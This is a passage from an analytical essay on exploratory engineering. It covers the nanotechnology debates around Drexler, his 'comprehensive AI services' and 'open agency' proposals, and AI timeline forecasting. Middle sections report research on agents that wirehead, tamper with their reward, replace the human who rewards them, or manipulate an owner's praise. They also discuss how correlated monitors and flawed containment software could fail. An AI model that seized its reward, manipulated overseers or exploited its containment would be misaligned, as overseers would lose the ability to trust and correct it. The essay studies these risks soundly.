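The other physicist he named was Richard Jones. In a blog post, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones (2004) found no obvious errors in the book and no broken physical laws, but he found that Drexler had left many vital components as "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism. Leaving out a mechanism is harmless only if a workable one exists. Jones doubted that one exists for some of these components, because surfaces attract one another strongly at this scale and heat keeps everything in motion.

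The effect of heat on a molecular arm is fairly easy to estimate. If the arm's tip resists displacement with stiffness s, its typical thermal displacement along one direction is

√(kT / s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the result is about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so a stiff enough arm can hit its target. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reply adds that probe microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature.

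Friction and heating are harder to judge for a whole factory. Smalley's 2001 article assumed a billion placements per second. Drexler's group replied that they had proposed a million, and that diamond-like machines running at Smalley's rate would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. In 2004 physicists in Leiden measured almost no friction between two graphite surfaces whose atoms were out of line, so dry sliding can work well in at least one case. Jones expected more serious trouble for devices in ordinary surroundings than for machines kept very cold in an ultra-high vacuum. His objection therefore counts more against tiny machines loose in the air or the bloodstream than against a sealed factory.

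Surfaces are a further problem, because the outer atoms of a very small diamond crystal tend to rearrange themselves into graphite. The reply on LessWrong cites adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms capping its outer bonds, which is stable enough to melt and recrystallise. But a machine has to uncap each site where it adds an atom. Moriarty considered hydrogen-capped diamond a very good choice, one of the few surfaces that keep their structure and that a machine could uncap one site at a time. He saw no support for the claim that the same scheme would work for nearly every element. The defensible existence claim is therefore much narrower than the popular claim that machines could build almost anything.

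Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, wrote that several of the issues Jones raised were well-known research challenges and "not showstoppers". That reply addresses objections to the physics, but not Jones's complaint about the route, which was that even the proponents disagreed about how to start. Drexler favoured starting with soft, protein-like machines, though nobody had explained how to get from those to hard ones. Freitas and Merkle wanted to work on diamond directly.

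In *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a doubt about the method's main safeguard, its reliance on settled science. He starts from the physicist Werner Heisenberg's idea of a "closed" theory, one that is finished and holds wherever its concepts apply, though how far they apply is a separate question. Physicists developed these theories for well-behaved laboratory phenomena, and nanoscale researchers stretch them to cover messier ones between the classical and quantum worlds. A designer who uses only accepted theories can still be working outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

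### The 2006 review

The United States Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules fall into place by themselves, as they do when ice crystals form. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the study as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious proposals as well.

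The committee found the proposals hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. It granted that the arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and placed them in the tradition of Tsiolkovsky's 1903 publication and current studies of space elevators, cables that would reach from the Earth's surface into orbit. But showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and the committee wrote that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It concluded that theorists could calculate the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiencies that such systems might eventually attain, but that nobody could reliably predict these or the best research path.

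The conclusion about performance could mean that nobody can say how good these systems might eventually become, which Drexler can accept because he claims only a lower bound. It could also mean that the calculated performance might be unattainable, in which case he has not established the lower bound. The committee's complaint about missing demonstrations suggests the second meaning. The committee did not say that the machines were impossible, and it recommended proof-of-principle experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* was favourable to the report, at least by comparison with earlier reports from Washington.

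### The first step on diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already started an effort of this kind, the Nanofactory Collaboration, in the early 2000s. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reconstructed its history with Moriarty's help in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). According to that account, the project had four stages: carry out mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures with it, run many such processes in parallel, and build a factory that could copy itself.

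The theorists simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface readily, but when the tool pulled away, lifting the pair back off took less energy than leaving it behind. A version of the tool containing germanium left the atoms in place in only one of five attempts, and a version with silicon never did. This is the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described. He was wrong to treat it as a law about all machines, but a designer can still run into it with any given tool.

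In a later paper, the theorists used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool succeeded every time. Titotal thought this very unlikely but did not claim enough expertise to be sure. When two calculations based on accepted physics disagree this much, Nordmann's worry about stretched theories looks justified, and only an experiment can settle the matter.

Moriarty's group, the project's only experimental team, tried to provide one. It began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. When a probe tip loses its atomic shape on silicon, the experimenter can often restore it by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to take the tip to a piece of metal to repair it and then bring it back. The group moved to silicon, where it flipped an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force.

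The collaboration apparently ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond, and titotal found hardly any papers on the subject after 2013. Work on related techniques has gone better. In 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface using only mechanical force. A British group has built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere, though changes in acidity drive it rather than mechanical force. A commenter on titotal's post knew of at least two private companies pursuing diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023. As of December 2026 nobody has built an assembler or a factory that makes more factories.

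None of this refutes *Nanosystems*. Moriarty's ten months on diamond showed how hard it is even to see whether the first step has worked, but that difficulty concerns how to build molecular machines, not whether they are possible. Still, the claim that they are possible has gained little experimental support since it was published in 1992, which is disappointing.

### The dates

Proponents of molecular manufacturing also made predictions with dates, which are easier to judge. Drexler made one in *Wired* in 1993, now recorded in a database at Elon University. He said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, and that with such devices a million of the supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. The date was extrapolated from a trend and was wrong. In 2015 the gates of the most advanced transistors were about 20 nanometres long, or nearly a hundred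 atoms. The prediction about supercomputers is a capability claim that doesn't depend on the date, and it remains untested.

Drexler came last in a set of 1995 predictions by seven members of the Extropians, a group of techno-optimists and libertarians who argued about the future online. The seven, who also included Szabo, predicted dates for technologies ranging from unlimited biological lifespans to machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective on how accurate the estimates had been.

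The ranking deserves some weight, but Drexler's errors were not independent. He expected molecular machines to enable both the repair of frozen bodies and the scanning of brains, so getting the assembler's date wrong meant getting those dates wrong too. He could also do better when less depended on a single invention. In 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

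| Year | Source | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Drexler | Molecular-scale devices around 2015 | Missed |
| 1995 | Drexler | Complete assemblers by 2026 | Missed |
| Early 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | First three stages by 2023, commercial factories by 2030 | First stage missed |
| About 2004 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group | A working fabricator "plausible" within a decade | Missed |
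| 2006 | National Research Council | Atomic-scale lithography in factories in about 40 years, if feature sizes keep halving every five | Not yet due |
| 2013 | Hanson | One to three centuries to full nanotechnology | Not yet due |
| 2023 | titotal | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever | Not yet due |

The first four expectations came from people who wanted the technology, and all of them were too early. Jones thought the 2004 estimate would have been highly implausible even if the science had been complete and only development remained. People who had studied the designs closely still could not accurately predict when the technology would arrive.

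### Hanson on suddenness

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson complains that Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible, but simply assumed that it would arrive suddenly. Hanson thinks the same physics is consistent with centuries of steady growth. Drexler himself describes a wide range of intermediate abilities between present technology and a full molecular factory, and Hanson saw no sign that progress through them had sped up since 1986.

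Much of what Drexler wrote about society depends on a quick transition to mature molecular nanotechnology. He worried that one country might gain a sudden military advantage, or that terrorists might obtain the technology before anyone was ready. According to Hanson, Drexler's only argument that the transition would be sudden was that a mature system could do many things quickly. Hanson answers that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but this did not allow the first nation with any industry to take over the world.

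Drexler has a stronger argument than this suggests, though it covers only the last stage of development. *Nanosystems* describes production systems that could double their own capacity in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram could grow to about a million tonnes in 30 doublings, or three and a half days, if materials, energy and cooling kept up. A complete factory could therefore spread very fast, but it doesn't follow that the first one would appear in a world with nothing like it. If earlier systems doubled in a year, and later ones in a month, many countries and firms might already own machines nearly as good.

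Drexler had conceded in 1986 that nobody can predict the pace of development. In 2003 he told Smalley that building nanofactories would take a multistage engineering effort, but did not say how long it would take. He also quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Together, the *Scientific American* article and Drexler's dates support both parts of that remark fairly well.

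### If and then

People can also confuse what is possible with what is expected without predicting a date. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that demands attention now. One of its examples is that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The reader ends up preparing for something introduced only as possible, though nobody has argued that it is likely.

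The sentence leaves out the chance that the technology arrives at all. A reader may be convinced that molecular factories, if built, would have a 90 percent chance of producing abundance. If the factories have a 5 percent chance of arriving within the period, the chance that they arrive and produce abundance is 4.5 percent.

Nordmann contrasts this with a warning that if current warming continues, much of the Netherlands will be under water within decades. People who hear that warning ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, so they give the "if" the attention it needs. He also distinguishes physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (what people can build). Exploratory engineering is supposed to connect the two, and the dispute over missing components and routes was about whether Drexler had fully done so.

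Drexler's letters to Smalley contain an example of the slide from showing that a technology is possible to forecasting when it will arrive. He argued that molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. This is true only if a rival could develop it within the period a government is planning for, which the analysis of molecular machines doesn't show.

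Nordmann's main practical complaint is that people waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. This goes too far as a general rule, because deciding which futures are incredible takes the kind of technical work he mostly leaves aside. The philosopher Armin Grunwald gives a more useful answer. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people first make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, and he would classify it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

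### The designs nobody remembers

Defenders of exploratory engineering usually point to rockets and satellites. In 1945 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world from three stations high above the equator. At an altitude of about 35,800 kilometres, a satellite there takes one day to go round the Earth, so it stays over the same spot. It has a line of sight to everything within about 81 degrees of the point beneath it, so three evenly spaced satellites cover the whole world except for small areas around the poles. Clarke's geometry was right, but he expected the stations to have crews, partly because radio valves burn out and need replacing. The first satellite in such an orbit, launched in 1964, had no crew.

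Epoch AI cites Clarke and Tsiolkovsky to show that the method can work, but concedes that it chose these examples to make its point. It adds that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

Suppose engineers publish 100 designs, of which 60 are sound, and people eventually build ten of the sound ones. All ten machines will work. If only 20 of the 100 designs had been sound, and people had built ten of those, the record of built machines would look the same. So we can't use a list of famous successes to judge whether a new design has a 60 percent or a 20 percent chance of being sound.

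Some designs turn out to be wrong. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and burn it in a fusion reactor, so it would never run out of fuel. Later analyses found that the scoop would probably cause more drag than the engine could overcome. Far more designs are still undecided. The historian Patrick McCray (2012) groups molecular manufacturing with the space colonies that enthusiasts planned in the 1970s. Nobody has built either or shown that either is impossible. An existence claim has no deadline, so a design can stay undecided indefinitely without counting as a failure, whereas a forecast for 2015 had failed by 2016.

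*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, reports the impression of someone who had gone through many old predictions that futurists have been much better at judging what is feasible than when it will arrive. The nanotechnology dispute fits this pattern on timing but cannot yet confirm it on feasibility. A fair measurement would start from a list of designs compiled before anyone knew how they had turned out, and would need specialists willing to check those that were never built.

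## Can exploratory engineering be applied to AI systems themselves?

A designer of molecular machines can look up the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms, but there is no such reference for what a future AI system will do with an unfamiliar task, because that depends on how developers design and train it. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard approached this problem by studying idealised agents with exact mathematical definitions. In 2019 Drexler instead argued about how people could divide work among AI systems, and said little about the systems' internal workings.

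### An agent that considers every possible world

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard point out that engineers mostly make AI systems safe by testing them and by proving facts about their programs. Both methods require a particular system, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to foresee hazards in classes of systems that nobody had built. They admit that this stretches Drexler's term "exploratory engineering", since the models they study may never lead to useful designs. They hoped for something like Butler Lampson's success in 1973, when he used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles.

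Their starting point is AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's definition of an optimal agent. AIXI acts in an unknown world one step at a time, and after each action it receives an observation and a number, the reward. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program is one possible world.
2. It gives each world a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the program in bits, so simpler worlds count for more.
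3. It discards the worlds that conflict with what it has observed.
4. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in each remaining world, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest weighted total.

In symbols, it maximises

value(plan) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) × reward(q, plan)

where the sum runs over all worlds q that fit the evidence so far.

Suppose only two possible worlds remain, with programs of 10 and 13 bits. The simpler world has eight times the weight of the other, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in the simpler world and nothing in the more complex one. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 20 in the more complex world and nothing in the simpler one. The expected reward is 0.89 for the left button and 2.22 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button. If no reward comes, it discards the more complex world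 and presses the left button from then on.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore rule it out as a subject for exploratory engineering. They use variants that assume the world contains only a finite amount of information. A finite computer could in principle run these variants.

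An agent that really tried every program, as AIXI does in principle, would need a computer larger than the universe. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of just 300 bits, the equivalent of less than 40 characters of text, and that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tsiolkovsky's rocket, by contrast, needed only known metals and fuels. Researchers have built a rough approximation of AIXI that learned to play Pac-Man, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that some experts see no fruitful path from there to human-level AI.

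### Agents that seize their own reward

In the 1950s, experimenters let rats press a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains, and the rats pressed it again and again instead of eating. Researchers call the equivalent behaviour in machines wireheading. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which AIXI-like agents would do the same. They assumed that an agent could use a "delusion box" to rewrite its own inputs, and that the agent's code was part of the environment, where other things could read and alter it.

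Suppose an agent maximises reward, which is at most 1 per step, and honest work earns it 0.8 per step. If the agent spends one step setting up the box and then gives itself the maximum reward, it receives 99 over 100 steps, compared with 80 for working. Over a long enough period, honest work can match the box only if it also gives the maximum reward at nearly every step. Once the agent is using the box, all it has to lose is the code that makes it work this way. Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable conditions such an agent behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to survive.

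They also looked at three agents with other aims. A goal-seeking agent can fake the observations that would show success, and a prediction-seeking agent can make its inputs trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved fully as intended, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it writes itself.

According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify whatever part of their environment produces their rewards. If that part is a person who presses a button, the agent will try to replace the person with something more reliable.

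Hibbard's solution, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was to have the agent learn a model of its environment and to replace its reward signal with a utility function based on the state of the world in that model. A cleaning robot rewarded for a dust-free camera image could cover the camera, but one that counts the dust in its model of the room would predict that covering the camera removes no dust. The solution also requires the agent to have some advance knowledge of its environment. Hibbard expected it to work for agents in the physical world, though not in every mathematically possible environment.

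The solution also relies on an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a utility function can refer to the agent's model and still favour self-delusion directly, so choosing that type of function does not by itself prevent self-delusion.

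Dewey proposed a different remedy, the value learner. Its designers give it a range of possible utility functions, rather than a single goal, and a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right. It maximises the average of these functions, weighted by how probable each is given the evidence. If it is 70 percent sure that its owner wants a tidy house and 30 percent sure that its owner wants quiet, it gives some weight to both. The difficult part is the rule about evidence. If the owner's praise counts as evidence, the agent may be able to steer the owner into praising whatever is easiest to deliver, and so shift the evidence towards easier goals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* examines this kind of manipulation.

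### From the theorem to a real system

Tsiolkovsky made an existence claim about rockets, but Ring and Orseau's result, that agents of a certain type will use the delusion box, has the form

∀a : A(a) → B(a)

or in words: every agent that meets assumptions A will show behaviour B. Mathematicians can prove this universal claim because they chose the definition of the class themselves, but someone still has to show that a real system belongs to it.

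Today's AI systems fit the definition badly. Developers often use rewards to train a language model (a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), but the rewards only adjust the numbers inside the model. A copy in ordinary use receives no reward, and it may not have been pursuing reward in training either. Trained systems sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which resembles what Ring and Orseau described and suggests that the hazard they found is real. But this behavior does not follow from their theorem, which also can't be used to predict how often or when it will happen.

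Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, the simplest agent that acts at random can sometimes do better than the most intelligent agent that follows fixed rules. An environment that keeps resetting the intelligent agent's memory can make it repeat the same mistake forever, whereas the random agent will eventually do something else. A proof of an agent's ability may therefore depend on an unstated assumption that its memory is secure.

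Theorems like these are most useful for refuting safety plans. If someone proposes that any sufficiently intelligent agent will be safe as long as people reward it for good behaviour, a single class of intelligent agents that seize the reward shows that the plan is incomplete. Researchers can show this on paper before anyone builds the agent.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent with goals of its own. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Drexler's main example is translation. An AI translation service might have more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person, and use all of it to choose better words, but its task would still end when the translation was finished.

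General intelligence also includes the ability to handle tasks that nobody has prepared for. Drexler answers that services can develop other services. Some would interpret a customer's request and ask questions about it, others would suggest designs, and others would build the new system, test it and monitor it in use. Together, the services could then take on almost anything, though no single one could. They could also do AI research, so on this account AI could improve AI without any system rewriting itself.

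Drexler also disputes the assumption that a group of rational systems must behave like one larger agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that if an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not carry over to groups. Suppose three AI advisers rank factory designs X, Y and Z, and the majority decides:

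- The first adviser prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

The group then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. No utility function can describe this, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. So a system of rational parts need not have a single goal, though it could. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unitary agent if they wanted to.

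### Possible, likely and desirable

In a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that the services model both describes how AI will develop and prescribes how to avoid its dangers. He considers this fortunate, because developers will adopt a safety strategy more readily if it fits what they are already doing. But the book makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Drexler's grounds | What would count against it |
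|---|---|---|
| Existence: services could together perform nearly every task at a superhuman level | Organisations already divide complex work, and services can develop new services | Important tasks that nobody can divide, or that only a self-directed agent does well |
| Forecast: services at this level will come before general agents | AI products in 2019 were mostly narrow and built for one purpose | General systems turning out to be cheaper or easier to build |
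| Recommendation: developers should keep to this pattern | People can test bounded systems before use and set them to check one another | Services that are dangerous in combination, or that lose out to agents |

Drexler links the existence claim to the forecast in a chapter headed "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argues that if services can do everything a general agent could do, people have little reason to build the agent. This adds the premise that people won't build a risky machine when a safer one would serve them as well. An analysis of what services can do doesn't support that premise.

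### Would people build agents anyway?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler before it came out, accepted much of its forecast in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

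Ngo gives his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he went. He can't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another to write the essay. He also notes that systems that learn a whole task from start to finish often beat systems made of parts that people designed. And if many services need the same mental abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system.

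The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in *Book Review*, found Drexler's picture so persuasive that he was embarrassed not to have thought of it himself. The human body has to run, lift and fight, he wrote, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. He questioned whether intelligence can be separated in the same way. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from, so people rely on common sense drawn from many fields. Training a system in simulated worlds might also produce an agent more easily than a service, perhaps without its designers noticing.

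Even if services can do everything that people need, someone may still build an agent. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out. The company saves time and money by removing the executive, and may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also expects researchers to favour agents because people tend to think in terms of individuals with goals. Alexander thinks there will eventually be pressure to build agents if services are less effective, and he could not work out why Drexler disagreed.

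It would take only one developer to build a dangerous agent. If 100 organisations were able to build one, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 95 percent. Drexler replies that AI services would by then be powerful enough to help people detect and contain such an agent. His reply depends on the forecast being right that these services will arrive first.

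Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, criticised the forecast for a different reason in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. The report appeared just before developers began to rely on foundation models, large models trained once on broad data and then adapted cheaply to many uses. In Barnett's illustration, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost about $1.1 trillion with a foundation model, instead of $100 trillion.

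These costs also affect when automation happens. In Barnett's example, developers automate nothing until they have spent the first $999 billion, and after that they can automate almost everything quickly. Only a few companies can afford that initial spending, and any flaw in their models may spread to every service built on them. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because small models are cheaper to run. He saw this as an update to Drexler's model, not a refutation. One commenter agreed, recalling that Drexler could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services fitting on one floor of DeepMind's building.

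### Drexler's revisions and the agents of 2026

Drexler went back over his report section by section in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now emphasised that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

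He conceded more about agents. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, but he accepted that language models had significantly weakened this argument. He also found it far from reassuring that a language model can take on the character of a dangerous agent when prompted. His existence claim and his recommendation survived the review, but he had largely conceded Alexander's point about what people would do.

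The essays in Drexler's newsletter continue the argument. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he calculates what specialisation could save. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the amount of training text. Developers usually increase both together, so

training cost ∝ (number of parameters)²

A model a tenth of the size therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the single large one. This comparison overstates the gain, since each small model would have to use part of its capacity for the same basic knowledge of language and the world. It also leaves out the work of finding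 data and experts for 100 different fields, which Drexler says has held specialisation back so far. He expects large models to remain in use as coordinators that pass work to smaller ones.

Drexler's evidence that companies were already reorganising in this way is weak. It consists largely of a footnote that one AI model wrote from another's research, and he tells readers not to cite its details as fact.

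Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, addresses the expectation that intelligent machines will have drives. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of the series, summarises his reasoning. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence we know has a will to survive. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's survival is not part of its training objective. Drexler accepts that a system pursuing an unlimited goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, but he thinks such goals are a design choice and don't come automatically with high ability.

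The overview also says that the work "is not an exercise in prediction". In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler explains that spectators estimate odds, whereas participants start from a successful outcome and ask what it would require. If success requires solving several problems, a participant working on one can assume that the others get solved. But the overview also says that his framework anticipated the direction AI has taken, and he can't fairly take credit for a forecast while declining to make forecasts. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, he is really trying to show people the range of systems they could build. It adds that he says little about when people would want agents even if they had powerful alternatives.

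Practice in 2026 partly supports Drexler. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 441* (January 2026) that he set several research agents to work before a hike. They read thousands of papers and wrote reports that he thought would each have taken him about a week. He planned to add "lieutenant" agents to hand out tasks while he slept, and said that colleagues were also learning to manage a fleet of AI systems. Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI through many interacting services.

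Each of Clark's agents had a bounded job and produced a report that he could check, much as Drexler recommended. But Clark was already looking for ways to give them work without being present, and he expected that they would soon act increasingly on their own, guided by a general impression of his goals. This is a smaller version of the step in Ngo's story about the chief executive.

Developers had also not moved to thousands of separate expert models. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) proposed coordinating many expert models because they thought the field was heading towards ever larger general ones, controlled by a handful of companies. In February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* was still urging researchers to turn towards specialized AI. So Drexler was largely right that work would be divided into roles, but he did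 not foresee that the same few general models would fill so many of them.

### Margins without a theory

Leonardo da Vinci could estimate the force in a crane but had no way to calculate the lift of a wing. Predicting how a trained neural network will behave is more like the wing problem. Developers can read every number inside a network, but they have no accepted theory for predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they make it larger, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will gain or how it will fail.

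It is hard to set a design margin for a neural network because nobody can put limits on its errors as engineers can for the load on a strut. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 out of 1,000 similar cases. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the estimate doesn't cover cases unlike those in the test. Ngo wrote that "we aren't smart enough" to understand how the best cognitive structures work. Szabo excluded wormholes because the science is too new. If Ngo is right, the same rule would exclude most claims about what goes on inside an advanced AI.

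Drexler reasonably replies that many useful claims about an AI system don't depend on how it works inside. A fuse limits the current to a kettle whatever has gone wrong in the kettle. Similarly, an AI agent that can spend money only from an account holding $10,000 cannot spend more than that, however it reasons. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* has a chapter on controlling systems whose workings nobody understands by limiting the information and resources that reach them. He later proposed an "open agency" model, in which some AI systems generate plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with the critics' help, and further systems carry it out in small steps while monitors watch. He specifies these roles but not what kind of AI fills them, so a general model could fill every AI role.

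Combining AI systems can also create a margin against errors. If a system gets each step of a 50-step project right 98 percent of the time, the whole project will succeed about 36 percent of the time. If a second system catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the project will succeed about 90 percent of the time. An engineer can measure the first system's accuracy and the second's correction rate by testing, without a theory of how either system works.

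The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. But AI systems built from the same foundation model may share blind spots. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that copies of a model share the same memories and mostly the same values, so a large group of them could behave much like a single agent. For this reason, Drexler wants critics and monitors with different training, but this is harder when only a few companies can afford to train the best models.

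Limits on what a system can reach also protect less as the system's work becomes more valuable. A service that only outputs text can still mislead the person who reads it, and a service that writes software affects every machine that runs that software. The limits usually depend on software too, and Drexler accepts that a superintelligent system could exploit any flaw in that software. He therefore wants software whose security has been mathematically proven.

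A comment on *The Open Agency Model* raises another problem, that a system can drift towards bad results even if every part behaves well. Companies made up of decent people sometimes do harm, and organisations can defend their goals as stubbornly as any individual. The commenter wanted someone to analyse particular architectures in detail. *Nanosystems* gave stiffnesses, speeds and error rates that critics could check, but Drexler's essays on AI give no comparable figures for an agency of AI systems, such as the share of bad plans that the AI systems reviewing them would have to catch.

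## How are AI timelines forecast, and how have the forecasts fared?

Nobody can calculate a neural network's abilities from its design, so nobody can calculate when one will match people. Forecasters instead define an event, look for comparable cases, extend a trend or build a model, adjust the result by judgement, and combine it with other people's estimates. Each of these steps can move the date by years. Once the deadline has passed, they score the forecast.

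### An event that can be checked

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such announcements premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test. Without an agreed definition or test, there is no clear way to score a forecast made in 2020 of "AGI by 2026".

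It helps for a forecast to name a specific test, but the result also depends on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Based on these scores, a forecast of "above 90 percent by the end of 2026" would be right only under the second set-up.

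*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews the whole field. It separates three events that people often treat as one: developers build an AI with a given ability, companies adopt it widely, and the economy measurably changes. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

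Forecasts can also differ by decades when the questions describe nearly the same event. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, and most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the time needed for deployment, but respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

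### Comparison cases

The next step is to ask how often similar things have happened. For AGI, the simplest comparison is with the field's own past. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events that have never occurred. After n trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began in earnest in 1956, and 70 years have passed without AGI. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of getting it in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

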